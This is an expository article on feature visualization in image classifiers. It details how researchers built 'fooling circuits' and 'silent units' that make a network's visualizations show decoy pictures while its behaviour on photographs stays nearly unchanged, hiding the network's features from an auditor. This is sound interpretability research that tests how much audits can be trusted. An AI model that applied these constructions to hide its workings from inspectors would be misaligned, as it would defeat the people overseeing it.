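# Networks whose feature visualizations do not reflect their behavior on natural images

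## Feature visualization and what it would mean for it to mislead

Feature visualization is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. It uses optimization to create a synthetic picture that strongly activates one chosen part of a network, and researchers treat the picture as a clue to what that part detects. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the underlying method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), using small grayscale images. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert worked out how to get recognizable pictures from large networks trained on photographs. The technique is now common in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

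Doubts about feature visualization grew when Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualizations they could choose at will, including a picture of the Mona Lisa, while the networks still classified photographs almost exactly as before. To judge what such networks prove, readers need to know how the visualizations are made and what people have claimed they show.

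### Units and activations

An image classifier is a chain of layers. The first layer computes numbers from the pixel values, and each later layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. A neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and a constant, and in most networks outputs zero if the total is negative. Its output for a given image is called its activation.

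Convolutional layers, which do most of the computation in many image networks, apply each small filter at every position of the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel. To give a channel a single activation value, researchers have to reduce this grid to one number. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses the sum of the squares of its entries. The literature uses "unit" for both a single neuron and a channel. In either case, a unit can be treated as a function f that takes an image x and returns a number f(x).

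Some units have a known meaning. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs, has one unit in its last layer for each of 1,000 classes, so its "feather" unit ought to respond to feathers. Units in the intermediate layers have no such labels. A visualization would be most useful for these units, but there is no known meaning to check it against.

Activation maximization is the search for inputs that make a unit's activation f(x) large. Searching a dataset yields the unit's top activating images, while optimizing an image from scratch yields a feature visualization.

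### Making the image

Erhan and colleagues wrote the task as a constrained maximization: find x* = arg max f(x) among all images x of a fixed norm ρ. Fixing the norm, a measure of the overall size of the pixel values, keeps the search from raising the activation just by scaling the image up. They began with an image whose pixels were random numbers between 0 and 1. They then computed the gradient of f with respect to the image, which gives, for every pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly. A small step along the gradient gives a slightly more activating image:

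x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

Here η is the step size. After each step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the dataset, and they stopped when the activation no longer grew much. The calculation is the same one used to train a network, except that it changes the pixels and keeps the weights fixed.

On a large network trained on photographs, this bare procedure mostly produces noise. Olah and colleagues describe the results as images full of nonsensical high-frequency patterns to which the network responds strongly. They did not fully understand why these patterns form, but part of the reason seems to be that many layers shrink the grid by skipping positions or merging neighboring ones, and each such layer adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient. The noise also seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small, often imperceptible changes that make a network misclassify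 them.

The first of their recipe's two main remedies is to change the variables. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform gives the strength and phase of each wave. The procedure optimizes these coefficients instead of the pixels, scaling the frequencies so that they all carry equal energy and recombining the colors so that they no longer correlate. Gradient steps in these variables push less strongly toward fine speckle. The change affects which of the many local maxima of f the search is likely to reach, but not which images are maxima. Olah and colleagues were not certain whether it did more than speed up the optimization.

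The other remedy is to transform the image at random before every step. The 2017 recipe shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, changes its scale by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, over 2,560 steps. A speckle pattern that works only at one exact alignment loses its effect when the image moves, while a curve or a patch of fur keeps it.

The procedure has changed little since. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, apply it to three convolutional networks and to a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. They state the whole loop in one line:

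z ← z + η ∇f(τ(F⁻¹(z)))

Here z holds the Fourier coefficients, F⁻¹ turns them into an image, and τ is the random shift, scaling and rotation.

The finished picture depends on the unit, but also on the random start, the choice of variables, the disturbances and the number of steps. It is at best a local maximum. Researchers get the most photorealistic visualizations by searching only among images that a generative model can produce. But Olah and colleagues point out that it may then be unclear which parts of the picture came from the network under study and which from the generative model.

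### Why not just look at photographs?

Top activating images are easier to get and recognize, but Erhan and colleagues saw several problems with them. It is unclear how many images to keep for each unit and how to combine them. A photograph also contains many things, and inspection alone may not reveal which of them contribute to the activation.

Olah and colleagues made this the main argument for optimization, which they say "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". If the photographs that most activate a unit all show dogs on grass, we can't tell from them whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass. Optimization starts from noise and adds whatever raises the activation, so if it produces a dog's face and no grass, that is a reason to think the dog matters.

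The same article acknowledges that photographs also have an advantage, because a dataset shows what activates a unit weakly, moderately and strongly, whereas optimization generally gives one extreme example. One unit in GoogLeNet, the ImageNet classifier also known as Inception-V1, appears to detect fur texture, but its visualization shows eyes and downward-curving edges, so a reader might conclude that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues optimized several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested fur texture instead. The dataset examples broadly agreed, and they included a spoon whose color and texture were close enough to dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, which no single concept covers.

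### What proponents claimed

Erhan and colleagues reasoned that the pattern to which a unit responds most "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". The activation of a third-layer unit is a highly irregular function of the pixels, so searches from different random starting points could easily have ended at different patterns. To their surprise, most of the nine starts they tried gave roughly the same pattern, both on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. The patterns were also fairly specific, in that the image optimized for one unit mostly did not activate the others strongly. But on patches 20 pixels wide the search no longer converged to a single pattern, and they thought it perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit as images grow. The ImageNet networks in later work commonly take images 224 pixels wide.

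The claim about causes and correlates is bolder, and it has lasted; Zhu and Cangelosi repeat it almost word for word in 2025. It seems right within limits. Apart from marks left by the regularization, what the procedure adds to an image does raise the unit's activation on that image, but it may not do so on photographs. A unit can have several sufficient causes of high activation, and the search ends at one it can reach from random noise, which may never occur in a photograph. For example, the high-frequency speckle in the noise images does cause the unit to fire, but Olah and colleagues set it aside because it does not help explain how networks work in real life. Their remedies suppress that kind of unnatural cause but are not guaranteed to suppress others.

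Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". They saw it as one building block to combine with other tools.

Researchers have since applied feature visualization beyond single neurons. Because many neurons each respond to several unrelated things, some researchers first train a sparse autoencoder and then visualize the features it learns. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, did this for an image classifier as one of several checks. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, did it for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. *ADAPT* (2026) extends feature visualization to language models by searching over prompts, and *Probing the Probes* (2025)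 uses it on directions in activation space that stand for concepts such as "car" or "cat". In neuroscience, *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes synthetic images that reliably drive responses in targeted regions of the human visual cortex.

### Decoupled units and two kinds of failure

A unit is decoupled if someone can change its feature visualization while its responses to natural images stay the same or nearly the same. Natural images here are photographs like those used to train and test the network.

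A feature visualization can be decoupled from a network's behavior on natural images because a function's values on one set of inputs do not determine its values on another. Photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays, and the optimizer works in a different part, starting from noise and producing a synthetic picture. The resulting image also tends to produce activations that photographs do not. Szokalski and Modrzejewski report one optimized image that drove a channel to 14.3, when its normal range was 3 to 5, and another that drove a sparse-autoencoder feature to 10.6, when its normal maximum was 3 to 4.

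The visualization of a decoupled unit is correct in the sense that the unit does respond strongly to that image. It misleads only a reader who takes it as evidence about photographs, but people ordinarily use it that way, and "real life" was the stated reason for suppressing the noise.

Geirhos and colleagues define an unreliable visualization method once in words and once in symbols, and the two definitions are not equivalent. In words, a method is unreliable if one can change a unit's visualization without changing its behavior on relevant test data. In symbols, a method m is unreliable if there are units u and v such that

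m(u) = m(v) and not u ~ v

where u ~ v means that u and v behave alike. The verbal definition describes the same behavior with different images. The formula describes the same image with different behavior.

A visualization method can give the same image to all units that behave alike without showing how they behave, and the reverse is also possible. A method that returns a gray square for every unit never gives different images for the same behavior, but it is useless because every other behavior gets the same square too. A method that prints a full table of a unit's responses to photographs, with a random number in the corner, gives different printouts for two units that behave alike, yet each printout fully describes the unit's behavior on those photographs.

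When units that respond the same way to photographs can have different feature visualizations, the visualization must depend on something besides that response. Anyone who controls this other factor can manipulate the visualization. This is a worry for an auditor, such as a regulator inspecting a network that its company may have reason to disguise. Geirhos and colleagues do not know whether such a scenario will become realistic, and they offer their constructions mainly as a proof of concept. For a network that nobody has tampered with, the constructions show only that a mismatch between visualization and behavior is possible, and measuring its size requires separate evidence.

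A feature visualization can mislead even when no one has manipulated the network, because the same image can go with different behavior. If a reader sees a picture of feathers and wants to know how the unit will respond to the next photograph, several incompatible answers fit the picture equally well. Some of this ambiguity is unavoidable, since no single picture can record a unit's response to every possible image. It becomes a failure when the behaviors that fit the picture differ on what the reader wanted to predict. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing where a unit's activation is highest and lowest does not guarantee even a correct guess about whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

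A single unit can exhibit both failures. Geirhos and colleagues built one that responds to photographs as a "feather" unit does but has the visualization of a "donut" unit. Its visualization therefore differs from that of a unit with the same behavior and matches that of a unit with different behavior.

### How much has to stay the same

Everything said about decoupling depends on what counts as unchanged behavior, and researchers have used standards of quite different strength.

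The weakest sense in which a network's behavior can stay the same is that the network as a whole classifies as accurately as before. Nanfack and colleagues retrained AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, to make every channel in one layer respond less to the images that had most activated it. In the channels they display, other photographs replaced all the original top images, but accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, to 56.2 percent. Geirhos and colleagues also lost less than half a point when they altered every visualization in the last layer of Inception-V1, though their method leaves the responses to nearly all photographs intact. Accuracy barely changed in both cases even though the interventions had opposite effects on the units, so it is very weak evidence about how any one unit behaves.

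A stronger standard is that the unit separates its class from everything else as well as it did before. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image of the class activates the unit more than a randomly chosen image from outside it. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The AUROC measures only the unit, so it can stay high while the network becomes less accurate. In one of the paper's altered networks, the "wolf spider" unit kept an AUROC of 1.00 while the accuracy of the whole network dropped from 76.13 to 66.58 percent. The standards are therefore ordered by how much each reveals about the single unit, and a careful study also reports network accuracy. The AUROC also requires a class to test against, which many units in the middle of a network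 do not have.

An even stronger requirement is that the unit ranks images in the same order before and after the change. Nanfack and colleagues measure this with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of every pair of images. A score of 1 means the order is identical, and −1 means it is reversed. Bareeva and colleagues used a rougher check, comparing only the 100 most activating test images before and after their manipulation. They divided the number of images in both lists by the number in either, and got 0.84 for an "assault rifle" feature and 0.56 for a wolf spider unit, or about 91 and 72 shared images out of 100. Both kept an AUROC of 1.00, which means perfect class separation, even though more than a quarter of the wolf spider unit's top 100 images changed.

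A unit can rank natural images in the same order as before and still behave differently. If every activation doubles, the order stays the same but the next layer receives different numbers. The strongest standard is therefore that the unit's activation on each natural image is exactly the same as before. Ranking and class separation are then unchanged too, as is accuracy if the rest of the network is untouched. Geirhos and colleagues prove that one of their constructions meets this standard, provided that an added classifier distinguishes photographs from visualizations without error. Another of their constructions adds units that output exactly zero on photographs, and the network's accuracy did not change. But they set the threshold that keeps those units at zero from the highest activation they had observed on natural images, so exact equality is well supported but not certain for photographs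 outside that collection.

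## Building a unit that tells visualizations from photographs

Geirhos and colleagues made their first decoupled units by adding a switch to a network. The altered unit outputs its usual activation for photographs, but when the input comes from an optimizer, it outputs the activation of some other unit, so its feature visualization is that other unit's picture. They call this a fooling circuit and took the idea from a car maker's cheating on emissions tests. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a page of the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes software in certain diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test.

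The switch depends on the optimizer's images being easy to tell apart from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues show one visualization run on Inception-V1 at steps 1, 8, 32, 128 and 512, and the image does not look like a photograph at any of these steps.

### The six units

The circuit has six units, labeled A to F:

- F is the original unit, whose behavior on photographs the circuit preserves.
- D is the decoy, the unit whose visualization people will see.
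- E is a classifier. It takes the input image and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a visualization run.
- B is a gate that passes on D's activation when E is 0 and outputs zero when E is 1.
- C is a gate that passes on F's activation when E is 1 and outputs zero when E is 0.
- A adds the outputs of B and C. It takes F's place in the network, so later layers receive A, and A is the unit that a reader would visualize.

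In symbols, with each letter standing for that unit's activation:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The gates B and C are ordinary neurons. B has a weight of 1 for D and −k for E. C has a weight of 1 for F and k for E, plus a bias of −k. The constant k is at least as large as any activation that D or F reaches.

The proof that the switch works takes two cases. Suppose that D and F both lie between 0 and k.

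If E = 0, then B = max(0, D) = D. Since F is at most k, C = max(0, F − k) = 0. So A = D.

If E = 1, then B = max(0, D − k) = 0, since D is at most k, and C = max(0, F + k − k) = F. So A = F.

For example, suppose k = 10 and an image gives D = 2 and F = 7. If the classifier outputs E = 1, then B = max(0, 2 − 10) = 0 and C = max(0, 7 + 10 − 10) = 7, so A = 7, matching F. If it outputs E = 0, then B = 2 and C = max(0, 7 − 10) = 0, so A = 2, matching D. If k were too small, C would stay above 0 when E = 0. With k = 5, C would be 7 − 5 = 2, and A would be 4 instead of 2.

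The proof also requires D and F to be nonnegative. Most units in the middle of a network meet this condition because they replace negative totals with zero. The raw class scores in the last layer can be negative, and a gate would turn those scores into zero. Adding the same large constant to every score beforehand avoids the problem without changing which class scores highest.

To reproduce D's picture, A must match D's gradient as well as its activation, because the optimizer follows the gradient. If E is 0 for the current image and for all images very close to it, then A and D are the same function in that neighborhood and have the same gradient there. The optimizer therefore takes the same step it would take on D. If E is also 0 at and around each later image, every later step is the same too, and F has no influence on the result.

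### When the classifier's output lies between 0 and 1

The proof covers only E = 0 and E = 1, but a trained classifier normally produces a graded score unless someone rounds it. With the same numbers as before and E = 0.5, B = max(0, 2 − 5) = 0 and C = max(0, 7 + 5 − 10) = 2, so A = 2. This equals D only by coincidence, because the gate produced it by subtracting 5 from F. If F had been 4, A would have been 0.

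In general, gate B subtracts kE from D and gate C subtracts k(1 − E) from F. For k = 10, D = 2 and F = 7, this gives:

| E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If the classifier is only fairly sure that an image is a photograph, the unit's response changes. At E = 0.9, the unit outputs 6 instead of 7. The amount subtracted does not depend on F, so weak activations disappear first. An activation of 0.8, for example, would become 0. A larger k makes this worse. With k = 100 and E = 0.9, gate C subtracts 10 and silences the unit. Geirhos and colleagues call k an arbitrary large constant. Any large k works when E is exactly 0 or 1, but with a graded classifier, k should be no larger than the proof requires.

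Rounding E to 0 or 1 removes this distortion, so the unit produces exactly F's activation for any photograph that the classifier gets right. If the classifier gets a photograph wrong, the unit produces D's activation instead, which may be far from F's.

A graded output also changes the gradient. Where gate B is open and E is above 0, A = D − kE, so the optimizer can raise A by lowering E as well as by raising D. Lowering E pushes the image further from anything the classifier labels a photograph. This helps the deception, though the resulting visualization may differ somewhat from D's.

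### The general lemma

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a more general result, which covers any optimizer. Let the optimizer start from random images and work on D, and call the set of images it passes through V. Call the set of natural images P. If V and P do not overlap, and D and F are nonnegative and bounded, then there is a neural network that computes a function N such that

N(x) = D(x) for images x in V, and

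N(x) = F(x) for images x in P.

Their version uses probability distributions with disjoint supports (a distribution's support is roughly the set of images it can produce), and the equalities hold with probability 1.

The proof builds the fooling circuit. Because V and P do not overlap, some function E equals 0 everywhere on V and 1 everywhere on P. By the universal approximation theorem, a large enough network can come as close as one likes to any continuous function, and so to E. (Supports are closed sets, so there is a gap between them in which E can move smoothly from 0 to 1.) An approximation is not yet good enough, since the gates need exact values, but clipping supplies them. If a network's output g is always within 1/4 of E on the two sets, then 2g − 1/2, cut off at 0 below and at 1 above, is exactly E there. A network can do this clipping with the same zero cutoff that its neurons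 use. Feeding E into the two gates then gives

N = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k),

and the two cases above complete the proof.

The formula printed in the paper for this step contains a slip. Unlike the one above, it feeds E into gate B but 1 − E into gate C. Under the paper's definition of the gates, C would then be max(0, F + k(1 − E) − k) = max(0, F − kE), so both gates would open and close together. N would be D + F on visualization inputs and 0 on photographs, which gives 9 and 0 in the worked example instead of the lemma's 2 and 7. Feeding E into both gates is consistent with the earlier lemma and gives the stated result.

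The printed definition of k has a similar slip, since it takes the maximum of D over both sets of images. The proof needs k to be at least as large as both D's highest activation on photographs, where B has to close, and F's highest activation on visualization inputs, where C has to close. The lemma still holds despite both slips.

The lemma requires very little of D and F, which need not have related functions or sit in the same layer. Its main condition is that V and P do not overlap. Mathematics can't settle whether this holds, because it depends on the images and the optimizer. Geirhos and colleagues call the condition plausible, citing how the images look during an optimization run and how well a real classifier separates V from P.

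### Swapping the pictures in a layer

Geirhos and colleagues first used the circuit to shuffle the visualizations of existing units across the whole last layer of Inception-V1. Each unit kept its own responses to photographs but took its visualization from the unit 100 places later in the list of classes. One classifier can serve the whole layer, but each altered unit needs its own pair of gates. Only the classifier needs training, because the original network already contains all the F and D units.

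Each resulting picture is a real visualization of a class unit, but it is attached to the wrong unit. The pictures show no sign of tampering, so a reader can't detect the swap from a picture alone. In the last layer, the class labels would reveal it, but a swap among the unlabeled units in the middle of a network would be harder to notice.

### Storing a painting in a filter

In the second use, D is a new unit built to encode a chosen picture. Gate B blocks D on natural images, so the circuit's builder can make D respond to anything.

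The method is a convolutional filter as large as the input image, 224 by 224 pixels. A filter of that size fits over the image in only one position, so it produces a single number:

D(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where the x's are the pixel values of the input, the w's are the filter's weights and b is a constant. Geirhos and colleagues set the weights equal to the pixel values of the picture they wanted to show, divided by 224² to keep the total from becoming too large. They did this with the *Mona Lisa*, Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* and a photograph of terrier puppies.

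Maximizing this unit recovers the stored picture. Changing pixel i by a small amount changes D by wᵢ times that amount, so the gradient of D is the list of weights, which is the picture itself, and it is the same for every input. Plain gradient ascent adds a faint copy of the picture at each step until the picture covers the noise. If the search fixes the image's norm, as Erhan and colleagues did, the unique maximum is a scaled copy of the weights.

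The random transformations in the standard recipe distort the result because the copies do not line up exactly. Geirhos and colleagues say that the method recovers the pictures "to some degree". They chose when to stop each run by eye. For the three stored pictures they stopped after 6 or 32 steps, compared with 512 for the three ordinary visualizations shown beside them. Longer runs gave similar pictures with oversaturated colors, as expected from a function whose gradient never shrinks, and the painting would still have been visible to a reader. They note that there is no principled way to choose the stopping point for ordinary visualizations either, so choosing by eye is a weak objection to the demonstration.

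Bareeva and colleagues manipulate visualizations by retraining a network without adding parts to it. They expect the fooling circuit to reproduce a target picture more closely than their method does, because a dedicated unit can store the picture precisely, but they did not compare the two.

### How well the classifier works

The method depends on E being able to tell visualizations from photographs. For E, Geirhos and colleagues used a small network with six convolutional layers of 16 channels each, which works directly on the input image. They suggest that a unit in a trained network might already separate the two kinds of input and could replace this small network, but they did not search for one.

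They trained the classifier on the roughly 1.28 million photographs of the ImageNet training set and on synthetic images from visualization runs. They ran the optimizer 35 times on each of the 1,000 class units of Inception-V1 and kept 15 images from each run, 525,000 in all. Including images from partway through the runs matters because the classifier has to recognize the early noise as well as the finished picture. If it missed the early noise, the optimizer would begin by following F's gradient. They held out a tenth of the synthetic images for testing, taken from different units than the training images.

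The classifier correctly labeled 99.49 percent of the held-out test set (99.66 percent of natural images and 99.31 percent of visualization inputs). If it mislabels one image during an optimization run, the optimizer takes one step in the wrong direction and usually has many more steps in which to recover. But if it mislabels a photograph, the unit's response to that photograph is wrong.

The classifier also worked on another network without retraining. Geirhos and colleagues tested it on visualizations from a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial examples, and it was right 99.19 percent of the time. They take this accuracy as enough to show that a fooling circuit would work in that network too, even though small changes to the input affect it less, because the lemma does not depend on how sensitive D and F are to such changes.

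### What changes on photographs

Installing the circuit in Inception-V1 lowered its accuracy on the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set. Top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the correct class gets the highest score, fell from 69.146 to 68.744 percent, a loss of about 200 photographs. Top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct class is among the five highest, fell from 88.858 to 88.330 percent.

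A rough calculation suggests that the loss comes from photographs the classifier mislabels as visualizations. The shuffled network gives these photographs scores that belong to other classes, so a correct answer almost always becomes a wrong one. If the classifier mislabeled about 0.6 percent of the validation photographs, and the original network was right about these as often as about the rest, top-1 accuracy would fall by about 0.4 percentage points and top-5 accuracy by about 0.5, matching the measured losses. The assumed rate is somewhat higher than the 0.34 percent error on natural images in the classifier's own test, but of the same order of magnitude.

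Accuracy can hide changes, because one photograph may go from right to wrong while another goes the other way. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also counted how often the altered network predicted the same class as the original. They did this on two collections of photographs that neither the network nor the classifier had seen in training:

| Photographs | Same prediction | Share |
|---|---|---|
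| ImageNet-V2 | 9,952 of 10,000 | 99.52% |
| NINCO | 5,797 of 5,878 | 98.62% |

ImageNet-V2 is a later collection with the same 1,000 classes, on which standard classifiers lose some accuracy. NINCO contains only objects that belong to none of those classes. The share of changed predictions is 0.48 percent on ImageNet-V2 and 1.38 percent on NINCO, nearly three times as large. Both shares are small, and Geirhos and colleagues reasonably describe the method as fairly robust. But the difference suggests that the circuit interferes more with predictions as photographs become less like the ones the classifier learned from, so an auditor would be more likely to notice something by testing with unusual photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also cite 99.49 percent identical predictions on ImageNet itself, but the main text of the same paper gives that number as the classifier's accuracy, so the ImageNet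 figure is less certain than the two in the table.

### What happens with a different visualization method

The classifier learned from images made with one recipe, so an auditor might try to evade it by using another. Geirhos and colleagues tested one such change by switching off all the random shifts, scalings and rotations while keeping the classifier fixed. The visualizations looked substantially different, but the classifier detected them with exactly the same accuracy. They add that training a classifier on a wider range of visualization methods would be fairly easy if necessary.

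This is good evidence that the circuit does not depend on the details of the standard recipe, but weaker evidence that it would work on methods that stay close to photographs throughout. Images made without the random transformations tend to contain more high-frequency noise, which if anything should make them easier for the circuit to tell from photographs. Photorealistic images, made by restricting the search to a generative model's output, would be a harder test.

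Starting the search from a photograph violates the lemma's condition. E is 1 for a photograph, so A behaves like F and the optimizer begins by following F's gradient. The image may eventually differ enough from a photograph that E switches to 0, after which the optimizer would follow D's gradient. The final image would depend on when that happens, and the lemma does not determine it.

### Traces that the circuit leaves

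Only A has a false visualization. D and F are still in the network, and visualizing either one gives its true picture. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that it is already a problem if a single unit's visualization can't be trusted. They leave it to future work to build a network in which every unit's visualization is misleading. Their answer is fair for a reader who looks up one unit, but less convincing for an auditor who visualizes every unit, since the auditor would find the true picture of F one step before A.

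The gates would also look peculiar. E is 0 for random noise and images close to it, so gate C outputs zero for all of them. If E is rounded, C's gradient there is also zero, so a search that starts from noise has no direction to follow.

The added parts can also be found without any visualization. The standard Inception-V1 has neither a convolutional filter the size of the whole image nor a second classifier attached to the input. Bareeva and colleagues point out that an auditor who can compute visualizations already has full access to the model and can inspect its architecture.

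The altered unit behaves nearly the same on photographs as before. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues write in their ICML 2024 poster that they can change visualizations arbitrarily while maintaining "identical behavior on natural input". The fooling circuit would need an errorless classifier to achieve that, and theirs makes a few mistakes per thousand photographs. With a rounded E, the altered unit responds to almost every photograph exactly as F does, and to the remaining few as an unrelated unit would. Averaging over many photographs makes this look like a slight change in every response. The paper's other construction, silent units, avoids this kind of error because it needs no classifier.

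## Building units that stay silent on photographs

In their second construction, Geirhos and colleagues replace the classifier with a threshold. A visualization usually activates a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so they add units with a threshold too high for photographs to reach. These silent units activate only when an optimizer pushes the activation past the threshold.

### The activation gap

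In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared how strongly channels in Inception-V1 responded to synthetic images and to their top activating images from the ImageNet validation set. They measured each response by averaging the channel's grid of activations. The synthetic images almost always produced activations about ten times as large.

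Averaging probably explains part of this gap, because an optimizer can repeat a pattern across the whole image, while a photograph may contain it in only one corner. A silent unit applies its threshold at each position separately, so the gap that matters for it may be smaller. The gap also seems to vary between networks. Szokalski and Modrzejewski described optimized images for Stable Diffusion whose activations exceeded the top of the normal range by less than a factor of three.

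### The altered block

In the original network, a convolutional block computes

y = ReLU(BatchNorm(Conv(x, Θ)))

Here x is the output of the previous layer and Θ is the block's filter. Conv is the convolution, BatchNorm rescales and shifts its result, and ReLU is the usual cutoff at zero. The altered block adds a second term:

ȳ = y + ReLU(Conv(x, Θ̄) + b), with Θ̄ = αΘ + βΘ⊥

The new filter Θ̄ combines the original filter with an orthogonal direction Θ⊥, and the constants α and β set their relative strengths. Because Θ⊥ is orthogonal to the original filter, changing the input along Θ⊥ doesn't change the original filter's response. Θ⊥ steers the visualization toward the decoy picture.

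The αΘ part leads the optimizer to the decoy. While the added term is zero, it contributes no gradient, so the optimizer only increases the original filter's response. As that response grows, the αΘ part also raises the new filter's response, until it crosses the threshold.

The bias b sets that threshold. It has to be negative enough to cancel the new filter's largest response to any natural image.

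### An example with two inputs

Suppose x has only two components, x₁ and x₂, and there is no BatchNorm. The original filter is (1, 0), so the original output is max(0, x₁). The orthogonal direction is (0, 1). With α = 1 and β = 4, the new filter is (1, 4).

Suppose also that photographs give values of x₁ from 0 to 3 and values of x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5. The new filter's largest natural response is then 3 + 4 × 0.5 = 5, so b = −5 and

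ȳ = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₁ + 4x₂ − 5)

For a photograph with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.25, the new filter outputs 3. Subtracting 5 leaves −2, which ReLU turns into zero. The altered block outputs 2, the same as the original.

Gradient ascent with a step size of 1, starting from (0.5, 0), goes as follows:

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Original output | Added term | Altered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
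| 3 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 18.5 | 26 |
| 7 | 9.5 | 8 | 9.5 | 36.5 | 46 |

For the first five steps the gradient is (1, 0), so only x₁ grows. x₁ leaves the natural range at step 3 and crosses the threshold at step 5. After that the gradient is (1, 0) + (1, 4) = (2, 4), and x₂ grows twice as fast as x₁. The longer the search runs, the more the orthogonal pattern dominates, and a larger β makes it dominate sooner. In a real network the optimizer changes pixels, so the earlier layers limit how far it can move x.

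The bias formula printed in the paper, which sets b to −α/β times the new filter's largest natural response, does not quite fit this account. In the example, b would be −1.25, and the photograph above would get an extra 1.75. The formula guarantees silence only if α is at least as large as β. Measurements on ResNet-50 suggest that the units built there did stay silent, so the problem is probably in how the paper states the scaling.

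### Results on ResNet-50

Geirhos and colleagues altered a randomly selected intermediate layer of ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They designed the added terms to make the visualizations of all 512 units in the layer resemble that of the first unit, and the resulting pictures were nearly identical. Top-1 and top-5 accuracy on the validation photographs did not change. The altered network also predicted the same class as the original for all 10,000 photographs in ImageNet-V2 and all 5,878 in NINCO, whereas the fooling circuit had matched the original's predictions on almost all of them.

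The ImageNet-V2 and NINCO results are more informative because they test whether the threshold also holds for photographs outside the validation set. If the threshold came from the validation photographs, accuracy on them could hardly have changed. None of the 15,878 predictions on ImageNet-V2 and NINCO changed, so the true rate of changed predictions for photographs like these is probably below about 1 in 5,000. This doesn't prove that every added term was zero, since a weak extra signal could leave the top class the same. But if the added units had fired often, some close decisions would probably have flipped.

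These 512 units almost literally fit the formal definition of unreliability, in which units that behave differently have the same visualization. The result is less convincing as a disguise, because an auditor who saw 512 matching visualizations in one layer would suspect something. A more careful deceiver would give each unit a different decoy. Geirhos and colleagues say they can make the visualizations show almost arbitrary images, although this demonstration uses only one.

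The method also worked on an earlier layer, on more than one layer at once, and when the search began from a randomly selected photograph instead of noise. Starting from a photograph causes difficulty for the fooling circuit but not for a silent unit, because the search raises the unit's activation wherever it begins. In the two-input example, a search that starts from the photograph at (2, 0.25) crosses the threshold after three steps.

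### An adversarially trained network

The construction depends on the activation gap, so a network with a smaller gap might resist it. Natural candidates are adversarially trained networks, which learn to correctly classify images that an algorithm has slightly altered to mislead them. The theory in the same paper gives some support for this idea. Visualizations become more informative when there is a strict enough limit (a Lipschitz bound) on how fast a unit's activation can change as the image changes, and robust networks tend to have lower limits.

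Geirhos and colleagues tried the method on the same robust ResNet-50 that they used to test the fooling circuit's classifier. Its training had covered changes of up to 4/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. The gap between activations from photographs and from visualizations was narrower in this network. For some units, certain photographs even produced slightly higher activations than the visualizations, so a threshold above every natural response would have left those units' visualizations unchanged. They therefore based the bias on the 99th percentile of natural activations instead of the maximum. The 512 visualizations again became nearly identical, and accuracy fell from 63.924 to 63.784 percent, a net loss of about 70 correct classifications out of 50,000 photographs.

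With this threshold, the added units are no longer strictly silent. If the threshold is exactly the 99th percentile across photographs, each added unit fires on 1% of them, and an average photograph activates about five of the 512 units. Each unit fires on the photographs to which its new filter responds most strongly. Because that filter contains part of the original, these photographs may well include some of the original unit's top activating images. The small loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the original unit's strongest responses were preserved.

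Robust training therefore gives the deception a drawback, but it did not prevent the deception in this test. This is expected, because the added block enters the network after training and the training does not constrain it. The altered network may also be less robust than the original, which an auditor could check by attacking it again. The evidence comes from one network trained at one strength. Stronger training might narrow the gap enough to make the drawback obvious, but it would not stop the fooling circuit, which does not depend on the gap.

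### Stopping below the maximum

Geirhos and colleagues concede that a visualization might avoid silent units if the search raised the activation only to a chosen level instead of maximizing it. In the two-input example, a search from (0.5, 0) that stops at x₁ = 3 never reaches the added term, so it shows only the original filter.

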